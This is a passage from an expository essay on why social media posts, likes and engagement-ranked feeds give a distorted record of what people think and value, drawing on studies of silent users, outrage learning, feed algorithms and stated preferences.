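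The researchers explain this as selection in two steps. An unpleasant atmosphere keeps out people who are sensitive to it, and those who remain either don't mind it or find it stimulating. The researchers also checked whether silent members were just quicker to take offence. They used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of each forum's comments, and these scores correlated at only 0.15 with how toxic individual members thought their forum was. Both the measured toxicity and people's sensitivity to it helped predict who took part.

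The researchers did not assign toxicity at random, though, and they measured these impressions while the discussions were under way. A person who writes a hundred comments will get more rude replies than one who writes two, and this alone could make heavy commenters rate a forum as toxic. That explanation fits the finding about silent members less well, because they had no replies.

The experiment tested two randomly assigned ways to make participation more equal. In two forums, members earned $2 for each day on which they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In another two, the researchers reminded members to be civil and stay on topic, and turned on Reddit's automatic filters. The last two forums had neither. Payments made participation significantly more equal, but most of the inequality remained. "There was some change, but not a huge one," Oswald says in the Max Planck Institute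 for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*.

The civility reminders had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity. This is weak evidence against moderation in general, because the discussions were already mild, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not remove comments for being rude. With only two forums per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

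The participants were mostly left-leaning and highly interested in politics, and they broadly agreed with each other. They also knew that researchers were watching, and their comments were longer and milder than the ones they wrote elsewhere on Reddit. An ordinary forum may well put off more people. Even in this friendly setting, some participants stayed silent because they disliked the tone, while others said that they "could not add anything" or felt intimidated by how sophisticated the others were. It would often have been wrong to interpret their silence as agreement or indifference.

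### Correcting for the silent

Suppose a hundred people have a view on the cycle lane. Ninety hold view A, but only 20 of them write anything, and they write one post each. The other ten hold view B, and each of them writes 50 posts.

| What the observer counts | View A | View B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20 | 500 | 96% |
| Writers | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| People | 90 | 10 | 10% |

Anyone who scrolls through this forum will think that B has won the argument. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review by Oswald, Schulz and three colleagues, finds the same gap between producing and consuming political content across periods, platforms and cultures. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, a summary of the review, Iyer (2025) writes that the gap distorts what users and researchers who study the posts believe others think. The researchers' findings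 then reach legislators and people who don't use social media. A language model's developers face the same problem, since next-word training on this forum would include 25 posts for B for every post for A.

Reweighting means counting some contributions more heavily than others so that the total better resembles the population. The simplest version counts each writer once, however much she posts. It requires only account names, and here it cuts B's share from 96% to 33%. It loses some information, because someone who writes 50 posts about a cycle lane may care about it more than someone who writes one, and strength of feeling is part of what people value. But the number of posts is a poor measure of that strength, and in the Reddit experiment it also depended on whether someone was the sort of person who comments online.

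Correcting the 33% to the true 10% is much harder. The 20 writers with view A stand for 90 people, so counting each of them as 4.5 people and each B writer as one would give the right answer. But an observer can't calculate those weights without already knowing how many silent people hold view A.

Researchers can sometimes correct for the difference between writers and the population by using characteristics they know for both, such as age. Suppose that 15 of the hundred people are under 30, that all 15 write, and that ten of them hold B. Of the 85 older people, 15 write, all in favour of A. Young people are then half of the writers but only 15% of the town. Weighting each age group by its share of the town puts B's share at 15% × 10/15, which is 10%. The correction works here because older people who stay silent have the same view as older people who write.

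Suppose instead that half of the town, half of the A writers and half of the B writers are under 30. The writers already match the town by age, so the weights change nothing and B stays at 33%. Silent people might differ from writers in how much they dislike arguments, which no census records. The Reddit experiment looks more like this case than the first one, since impressions of the group predicted silence and demographic characteristics didn't.

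The posts establish very little about the town without some assumption about the 70 silent people. Support for B could be anywhere from 10%, if all 70 hold A, to 80%, if they all hold B. This range is always as wide as the silent share of the population. For UK social media users, Ofcom's figures would make it about 51 points wide on any question, even if every user who posts had posted about it. More posts from the same writers would not narrow the range, but asking a few dozen randomly chosen silent people would narrow it a great deal.

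Oswald and her co-authors recommend recruiting and surveying people first and collecting their posts afterwards. The review also suggests that platforms show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. Readers would then at least know when thousands of people had seen a thread that only 30 wrote in, though they still wouldn't know what the rest thought.

Reweighting also doesn't change the content of the posts. If Ruth called cyclists parasites because blunt comments get votes, counting her once instead of fifty times makes her less prominent in the record, but it still misrepresents her.

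### Posts that no person wrote

So far this section has assumed that each account belongs to one person who writes their own posts. Kim and Noh checked for automated commenting on Naver by searching for users who repeated themselves, and found only a small number, which they judged unlikely to affect the results. But their data end in 2020, and a language model can now word the same opinion differently every time, so a search for repetition would miss it. Participants in the Reddit experiment reported almost no use of ChatGPT to write their comments in mid-2024, but they were a small group who had agreed to be studied. Neither finding establishes how much of the text on a large open platform is AI-written today. Ofcom reports that 54% of UK adults were using AI tools by late 2025, so the older figures are probably too low for the present.

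Automated accounts may also be hard to spot from how much they post, because AI agents can produce the same kind of lopsided activity that people do. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) studies Moltbook, a site where AI agents write the posts. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and 1 when a single account contributes everything. The coefficient was 0.839 for Moltbook and 0.679 for Community Notes contributors, who are supposed to be human. In the invented forum, it is 0.63 if the observer counts only the 30 writers and 0.89 if she counts all hundred people.

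The structure of a conversation might be a better clue. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and finds that the agents' conversations are less coherent and involve less back-and-forth. But differences between whole sites may not help much in identifying a single agent that is replying to people.

How AI-written text affects the record depends on who is behind it. Suppose Ruth writes a letter requesting two disabled bays and asks a chatbot to make it polite. An observer can infer that she cares about the bays, but shouldn't infer much from the courteous tone, because the wording is partly the chatbot's. Posts from an automated account, however, are evidence of what its operator wants readers to believe, and one operator can run many accounts.

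If a supporter of B sets up 30 automated accounts in the invented forum and each posts once, B's share of posts rises only from 96.2% to 96.4%. But its share of writers doubles from 33% to 67%, because 40 of the 60 accounts now support B. Counting each account once is the easiest way to correct for people who post too much, but also the easiest to manipulate. It would be reliable on a forum that checked that every account belonged to a different person, but many forums, including Reddit, let people write under pseudonyms.

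## How likes and audiences change what people write

A forum's votes could change what people wrote even if the forum could check that every account belonged to a different person. Suppose Ruth's first comments about parking were long and fair-minded, and got two or three votes each. One evening she lost patience, posted a single rude line and got 90 votes. She never decided to become ruder, but her next two comments were shorter and sharper than her first ones.

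Psychologists call this reinforcement learning, in which people repeat behavior that gets rewarded. Ruth could also have picked up the forum's tone before anyone voted on her comments, by reading what other people wrote and imitating it. This is called norm learning. A change in her writing after a popular comment suggests reinforcement. Norm learning is harder to detect because she may have adapted before she posted anything.

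### Learned outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for both kinds of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked flight.

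The researchers counted a tweet as outraged if its writer seemed to be reacting to a violation of their own morals, felt something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. Sadness alone didn't count. Annotators labelled 26,000 tweets from five controversies, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. It was right about 75% of the time. That is too unreliable for judging a single tweet, but the classifier can track changes across thousands of tweets if its mistakes don't vary with the number of likes.

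For each person and day, the researchers then tested whether likes and shares for the previous day's outraged tweets predicted more outrage. Such a link could also arise because popular users get more likes and shares on all their tweets, an infuriating news story can last all week, or people tweet more after a day when their tweets do well. The researchers therefore adjusted for followers, the number of tweets, the past week's outrage, and the feedback that other tweets received. After these adjustments, someone who got twice the usual feedback for outrage expressed 2–3% more of it the next day. The same analysis of negative tweets in general found a weaker effect in the political group and none in the other.

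An increase of 2–3% is small. In the earlier invented example, votes raised the chance that someone without hostile values would write a hostile post from 10% to 40%. A 3% increase would raise it only to 10.3%, which would barely affect what an observer should conclude from one hostile post. It would take 47 such increases in a row to reach 40%, and the study doesn't show that they build up this way. However, people who had been tweeting for longer responded less, so some of them may have done most of their adjusting before the period studied. In that case, the daily figure would understate the total effect of likes on their writing.

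To study group norms, Brady and colleagues estimated the politics of the more than 27 million accounts that people in the study followed or were followed by. People in more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for how extreme each person was. They also responded less to likes, perhaps because they had already learned from their feeds what was normal. But the researchers used political extremity as a stand-in for how much outrage those accounts expressed, which they could not measure. Outraged people may also choose extreme networks.

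Two experiments with 120 people each were designed to test cause and effect. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a mock network. Half the participants saw a feed with nine tweets expressing outrage, and the other half saw a feed with none. Each participant then had 30 turns to share one of two ready-made tweets, one expressing outrage and one neutral, and saw how many likes it got. On the first turn, before any likes, people who had seen the outrage feed chose the outrage tweet with odds of about five to one, while people who had seen the neutral feed tended to choose the neutral tweet. In the first experiment, outrage tweets got more likes, and both groups chose them more often over the 30 turns.

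In the second experiment, people received likes for following their group's norm. Those in the neutral group learned to share neutral tweets, so likes can encourage restraint as well as outrage.

These participants could earn a bonus for collecting likes, and the researchers had told them to learn what the network preferred. They wrote nothing themselves. The experiments therefore show that people can work out what a crowd rewards and supply it, but not that they would change their own words for likes alone. The Twitter data contain people's own words, but can't prove that likes caused the change. Together, the experiments and the Twitter data make it likely that people learn some outrage from likes, but they don't show how much of a typical user's outrage is learned.

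### Reward-learning models of posting

If likes work as rewards, they should also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a theory of how quickly animals press a lever for food. Their main equation describes how well a post turned out, compared with what its writer had come to expect:

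δ = *R* − *C*/τ − *R̄*τ

- *R* is the number of likes the post received.
- τ is the gap between one post and the next.
- *C* is how much effort posting costs this person.
- *R̄* is the average net reward per unit of time that the person expects.

Posting in quick succession is tiring, so the effort term, *C*/τ, is large when the gap is short. Waiting longer means missing out on likes, a loss of *R̄*τ. After each post, the expected reward changes to *R̄* + αδ, where α is how fast the person learns. If a longer wait than last time went with a better result than expected, the next wait tends to be longer still.

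For a given number of likes, the gap between posts that best balances the effort of posting sooner against the reward missed by waiting is τ = √(*C*/*R̄*), where *C* sets how much that effort counts and *R̄* is the average reward. With *C* = 16 and *R̄* = 1, the best gap is four days. If the average reward rises to 4, it falls to two. The model therefore predicts that someone who gets more likes will post more often, even if she has no more to say.

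Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate did. The gaps between posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the estimated average reward was high. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes while the researchers varied how many likes they received. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

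Another large dataset seems to contradict this. In *Why People Post*, Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann (2024) analysed more than 1.2 million posts by 3,500 users and found that people posted again sooner after getting fewer likes. They think people feel their status has dropped when a post gets few likes, so they try again. The two findings could both be true, since one concerns the likes on the last post and the other a running average. Someone might post more during a month when their posts get many likes, and still post again sooner after one that gets few.

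People also post out of habit. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how often 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best models combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of the response. Frequent posters, men and older users showed more signs of habit. Since a small share of frequent posters writes most of the text, recent likes may explain less of the posting in the record than of a typical user's posting. Earlier likes may still have shaped the record, because a habit often begins with behaviour that was once rewarded. A user might keep posting at the same pace long after the likes stopped.

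All these models concern when people post. They leave open whether the same people also change their opinions or their tone.

### Experiments that change the feedback

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes the largest experiment on feedback to writers, which Twitter ran on about 4.9 million users over two weeks in 2021. For a random third of them, Twitter multiplied by 16 the scores that decided how prominently it showed their tweets. This let more people see and react to the tweets, without Twitter adding any fake likes.

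The boosted users received 724 reactions on average, compared with 269 for the others. But the median was 8 in both groups, so the boost mostly helped people who were already getting attention. In the following two weeks, boosted users spent about six more minutes on Twitter than the others, an increase of 1%. The researchers estimated that one extra reaction added about eight seconds for the average user and more than two minutes for users in the most responsive 1%. Reactions also led people to tweet more.

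Because the effect of likes varies between people, a single correction for it across a forum's posts would be too strong for most writers and far too weak for a few. Mummalaneni and colleagues measured how much people wrote but did not measure how angry their posts were.

*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram, who followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. People who attract downvotes may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the fact that some falls in karma (a user's public reputation score) are more noticeable than others of the same size. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100. Users who had the more noticeable kind of fall were more likely to post again, and they kept posting more until their karma recovered. They also stayed in the communities that had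 downvoted them.

The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* found that when an intensely worded comment's score fell below zero, its writer tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the topic. The comparison was with comments that lost votes without their score changing sign. The paper found no equivalent moderating effect from positive feedback, and it suggests that users are managing their reputations. The result covers only people who raised the topic again, so it leaves out anyone who dropped the topic after being downvoted.

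The milder comments aren't necessarily more sincere. If a writer would endorse her own contempt, votes that push her to be polite distort the record just as much as votes that push writers into contempt they wouldn't endorse. An observer who reads Ruth's second, gentler comment can't tell whether she has reconsidered or has only learned what people on the forum will tolerate.

Simple reinforcement also fails to explain a finding from Gab, a network that tolerates hate speech. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) started with a thousand hateful posts and tracked what their writers posted next. Likes and approving replies were followed by less toxic posts in the short term. Perhaps approval gave these writers what they wanted. Their next posts may also have looked milder because the study began with some of their worst.

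*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on what people write. The researchers randomly assigned 2,282 American adults to one of three versions of a new app, which differed in their instructions and buttons. Each person discussed energy and climate for 15 minutes, with AI bots playing the other users.

| Version of the app | Posts with a question mark | Average toxicity of posts (0 to 1) | Comments per person |
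|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a "Like" button | 52% | 0.043 | 4.6 |
| Welcome message asking users to spark curiosity | 75% | 0.028 | 4.1 |
| Same message, a prompt asking "What are you curious about?", and a "Thought-provoking" button instead of "Like" | 79% | 0.030 | 4.1 |

Most of the change in posts came from the welcome message, and the new prompt and button added no statistically significant further change. Replies to other people's posts hardly changed. Some of the effect was simply people following instructions, since the message told them to ask questions. But real forums also have rules and welcome messages, and a researcher who collects the posts years later may never see them.

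Neubrander and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on intellectual humility before and after, with items such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Scores changed no more in the curiosity versions than in the ordinary one, which is unsurprising because 15 minutes is unlikely to change a person's character. Yet an observer who inferred open-mindedness from question marks would have found one group far more open-minded than another, even though the researchers had created the difference with a few sentences of text.

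### Writing for an audience

People also adjust what they write to the reaction they expect, so an audience can influence a post even if it gets no likes. Ruth wants to seem a good daughter and a reasonable neighbour, so she chooses which parts of her opinion to show, both online and offline. Offline, she can complain about cyclists to her sister and be tactful with a colleague who cycles to work, but on the town forum both of them read the same comment. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, called this mixing of audiences "context collapse". Ruth can write something bland enough for everyone, write for one group and accept the consequences, or write nothing.

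*Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) measured how often 3.9 million users started to type something and didn't post it within ten minutes. Over 17 days, 71% of them did this at least once. They abandoned a third of posts and 13% of comments, which fits the idea that people hold back more when they can't tell who will read what they write. But people with more politically varied friends censored themselves less, which is the opposite of what context collapse, the merging of different audiences into one, would suggest. The study recorded only that people had typed something, so it can't show whether the missing posts were insults, confessions or typing errors.

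People sometimes post opinions they don't hold, which makes the record misleading as well as incomplete. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people weigh the reputation they would gain by conforming against the discomfort of not speaking their minds. If Ruth's neighbours all seem to support the cycle lane, she might write that she supports it too, even if she doesn't. Her comment then adds to the pressure on the next person, so a whole town can end up praising a plan that most residents privately dislike.

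People may have good reason to expect punishment for even mild departures from their group. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler (2024) in which American adults read about people who had taken steps to learn about an opposing view. In most versions, participants thought less of those people for it. If Ruth asked the local cycling club why it wanted the lane, other drivers might think less of her too, so she might have good reason not to tell them. Disagreement doesn't always make people go quiet, though. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) suggests that conflict, as well as agreement, may drive polarization online.

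X provided a rough test of preference falsification when it made likes private. If users had been hiding their approval of disreputable posts, likes for those posts should have risen. *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) compares 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts before and after the change and finds no detectable rise relative to either safer accounts or reposts. In a separate survey experiment, 203 users said they were a little more willing to like risky posts in private, but the average likelihood of liking them did not change significantly. These results are decent evidence that users were not hiding a large amount of approval on X. They are weaker evidence about whether people hide their views when they write posts, because a like takes one tap and commits a person to much less than a sentence under her own name.

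### Learned distortion or a value finally voiced

On Kuran's account, likes can also help people say what they really think. If Ruth has kept quiet because she thinks she is alone, she may learn from 90 votes that she isn't. Her next comment may be angrier because she finally feels safe to say what she has thought for years. Her earlier, politer comments would then be the less accurate record of her views. Passion is also normal in politics, and the journalism researcher Gina Masullo, interviewed in Undark's *Researchers ask does enforcing civility stifle online debate* (2022), argues that people in a passionate political discussion won't always express themselves perfectly.

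We can't distinguish between these explanations using the posts alone. Suppose Ruth could privately rate how strongly she objects to cyclists' behaviour from 0 to 10, and an observer could rate her posts on the same scale.

| What happened | Private view before likes | Private view after | Post before | Post after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She found the courage to speak | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| She learned to exaggerate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
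| The forum changed her mind | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Her posts are the same in all three rows, so an observer can tell the rows apart only with private ratings taken before and after the likes. Brady, Luo and colleagues, in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, collected similar reports by asking Twitter users how outraged they had been while writing particular tweets. In a better experiment, researchers would ask people privately about a specific issue before anyone posts, randomly vary the likes, and ask again afterwards. If likes bring posts closer to the earlier private answers, people are becoming more willing to say what they think. People are learning to exaggerate if their posts move away from those answers while their private views stay the same.

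None of the experiments described above does all of this for outrage. The curiosity experiment comes closest because it measured disposition before and after. Its pattern resembles the second row, since the writing changed but the disposition didn't. However, it measured a general trait, not what people thought about energy. Brady's second experiment also suggests distortion, since people learned to share whichever tone the likes favoured. Someone who was only waiting for permission to be angry should be harder to train in the other direction. But those participants were earning a bonus, and sharing a stranger's tweet takes little commitment.

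Hiding the vote counts would only partly show whether Ruth means what she writes. If she kept writing angrily without them, she might mean it, or she might have formed a habit.

Even if Ruth's posts matched her private anger perfectly, they might not show her considered values, because people can be sincerely angry in ways they would rather not be. To find out, a researcher could show her the old comments some weeks later, without the vote counts and with the facts about the lane and the pharmacy, and ask which she would post again. She might keep the complaint about the parking spaces and cut the word "parasites". In that case, the votes would have led her to use the insult but not to make the complaint.

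## What clicks and shares show about what readers want

Most people who saw Ruth's comment wrote nothing, but 210 of them upvoted it, others shared it, and the app recorded how long each person stayed on the thread. Platforms use such reactions to decide what to show people next, and AI developers can use the public ones to label which text people prefer. Both uses assume that readers react to what they want.

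### How a feed turns reactions into a ranking

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a platform's recommender system first removes clearly illegal posts, then picks candidates for each user, and finally ranks them. The platform wants to keep people entertained so that they see more adverts, but that goal is too vague to rank posts by, so it uses predicted reactions as a measurable substitute.

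For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will react in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The system multiplies each chance, *p*, by a weight, *w*, that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

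score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a feed that counts only likes and replies is choosing between two comments to show one of Ruth's neighbours. (The chances are invented.)

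| Comment | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful request for two disabled bays | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.15 |
| "Cyclists are parasites" | 4% | 1% | 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31 |

The neighbour is more than twice as likely to like the careful comment, but the insult gets twice the score. The formula also counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

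### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether this kind of ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and their own emotions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about political tweets.

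The newest-first feed is a useful comparison because it reflects whom people chose to follow. If someone follows angry people, both of her feeds will contain angry posts, and only the extra anger in the algorithm's feed comes from the ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the newest-first feed.

| Participants' ratings | Algorithm's feed compared with newest-first |
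|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

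Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so predicted reactions contain some information about what people want. For political tweets, however, they preferred the newest-first selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when they see the algorithm's feed. Someone who measured only time spent would have concluded that the algorithm served users better, including on politics.

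The gap in stated preferences is modest, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only a few moments of each person's use of the site. But it does rule out the simplest defence of the feed's political anger, that people had asked for it by following angry accounts.

### What people share

Posts about political opponents spread especially well. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word naming the other side, such as an opposing politician's name or "leftist" in a conservative's post, was associated with about 67% more sharing. Words naming the writer's own side made no reliable difference. Negative words were associated with 14% more sharing and positive words with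 5% less. The effect of naming opponents was about twice as large for members of Congress as for news outlets.

However, a word count doesn't show whether a post expresses contempt or reports news. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, and 82,886 people shared it. Some of them were probably gloating, and others may have thought their friends ought to know. Posts about opponents attracted more "angry" and "haha" reactions, so hostility is probably part of the explanation. But a reader can be angry about what a politician did without wanting more insults in her feed.

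Moral language has a smaller effect. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, studied words that express emotion about right and wrong. An earlier study had found that messages were shared 20% more for each such word. The researchers found 15% when they repeated the study with 849,266 messages, and an average of 12% across 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages. At 12% per word, a message with three such words would be shared about 40% more than one with none.

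That average combines topics with very different results. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language on Chinese social media spread widely when people blamed individuals, but that the effect weakened or even reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. Readers' appetite for moral outrage therefore seems to depend on the topic, so a platform couldn't measure it once and apply the result everywhere.

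The number of shares also depends on how many people saw a post. Suppose 1,000 people see the careful comment about disabled bays and 20 share it, while 10,000 see the insult and 100 share it. The insult has five times as many shares, but only 1% of its readers shared it, compared with 2% for the careful comment. A developer who used only share counts would label the insult as the preferred comment. And if the platform showed the insult to more people because its ranking system predicted more replies, the label would partly reflect how much weight the platform gives to replies.

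### Likes and reposts compared with replies

Some reactions match people's values much better than others. Epstein and colleagues gave American users of X a questionnaire on Schwartz's nineteen values and used a language model to identify the values in the posts on their feeds. They then calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts people followed averaged 0.30.

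| Values compared with the person's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did, but replies hardly matched them. This is good evidence that some engagement is deliberate, although the data include only 961 reactions, from 149 people. In a second study, the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) and were again contrary to Democrats' values (−0.20).

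Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that offend them, and that the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. The study didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. Although replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, they would supply about two-thirds of the total weight if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction.

A reply to an offensive post can also express a person's values. The man who told Ruth that drivers like her would kill a child was probably defending something he cares about. Because the researchers coded the values in the post being answered, his reply would count as a mismatch. The ranking system would be wrong to treat his reply as a sign that he wants more posts like hers.

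### Feeds built from what people say they want

If reactions are ambiguous, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by ranking about 20 tweets for each participant by whether that person wanted to see more like them, then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's.

It also favoured the reader's own side more. Partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other side were removed, and hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's side were removed. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This may be partly because the pool of tweets was small and the engagement algorithm had picked half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which the participants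 hadn't asked for, they greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found a different pattern when people chose for someone else. The researchers first asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to scroll through eight news posts for one minute and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources, but hadn't reacted to those sources any more than to low-quality ones.

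This study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers kept only people who showed one. Their test was also lenient, counting anyone who reacted to a type of low-quality post and later gave that type one coin or none. Giving one coin is hardly a rejection, since an even split would give each post 1.25.

In interviews, the same people built a feed for an invented person with known politics. Most chose reliable sources and a mix of political views, and their feeds differed more from one ranked by total engagement than random feeds did. People may want agreeable posts for themselves but believe that a good feed should challenge its reader. They may also have just wanted to look fair-minded to the interviewer. Two participants wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust, and their feeds ended up much like one ranked by engagement. Their stated preferences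 were sincere but too poorly informed to count as considered values.

A platform could also ask about values in general instead of asking about every post. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, each of Schwartz's nineteen values gets a weight from −1 to 1. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system multiplies each score by that value's weight and adds the results. The arithmetic is the same as in engagement-based ranking, with values in place of predicted reactions. If Ruth sets caring to 1 and dominance to −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for dominance gets 3 points.

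To check that the result meant something to users, the researchers showed 141 people two versions of their own feeds and asked which contained more of a value they had ranked highly. They chose correctly 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were much better at recognising some values, such as care for nature, than others. The test shows that people can recognise their values in a feed, but not whether they prefer that feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what people want to see may not match their personal values. For example, someone who values caring for family above everything else might still open the app for football jokes.

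### Aspirational answers and accidental clicks

Economists often trust choices over answers, because answers don't commit people to anything and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Someone who says she wants more foreign news but never reads any may be describing the person she would like to be. Her answer could still be useful evidence of her considered values, but it could equally be one that sounds respectable and that she would abandon after a week of foreign news. People can also answer carelessly. Milli and colleagues asked the same questions about some 20 tweets in a row, and although they excluded people who failed attention checks, they couldn't rule out fatigue.

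Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that users of a mobile news app had listed with six months of records of their behaviour. The lists included the user's most-clicked category for 77% of 698 users, but randomly swapping the lists between users still produced a match for 62%. On average, only about 23% of the categories that appeared in either a user's list or their three most-clicked categories appeared in both.

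The extra clicks may be sensible choices, since a person who lists politics and science as her interests may have good reason to read about a flood in her town. But 65% of the clicks came through the app's headline sections, so many of them also reflect what the app's designers made easy to find. Park advises platforms not to rely on clicks alone to judge what readers prefer.

### Experiments that change the feed

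*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days as they used the site. The experiment, which later appeared in *Science*, raised some people's exposure to partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes and lowered other people's. More exposure made people sadder and angrier straight away. Less exposure didn't reduce how much they liked and shared posts, as Milli and colleagues note, though it should have if hostile posts get reactions because readers want them. People apparently found other things to react to.

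Facebook got a different result when it tested a feature that demoted posts users had rated "bad for the world". Engagement fell and the company did not approve the feature, according to reporting that Rathje and colleagues cite. The two tests covered different platforms and kinds of post, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that reactions to hostile posts show a demand for hostility in some settings, while in others the same readers would react just as much to something else.

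A feed can also change the choices that researchers treat as deliberate. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American X users to an algorithmic or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Moving to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect, and neither change significantly affected how people felt about the two parties.

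The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. They may have found accounts they valued, or they may not have bothered to unfollow them. Either way, the accounts someone follows partly reflect what an earlier algorithm showed them. The Twitter audit used followed accounts as its baseline, so if the algorithm had already led people to follow angrier accounts, comparing the two feeds would understate its total effect.

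The feed affects which accounts get people's reactions, even when people follow the same accounts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that without algorithmic curation, people would react less on average but spread their reactions more evenly over the leading accounts they already follow. An observer would then infer different favourites from those reactions, even though people's tastes had not changed.

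### Using a platform while wishing it did not exist

In the model of two selves, some engagement is a failure of self-control. But even a calm, well-informed decision to use a platform can be poor evidence that someone is glad it exists. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had consequences, because the researchers said they would later pick a dollar amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept it.

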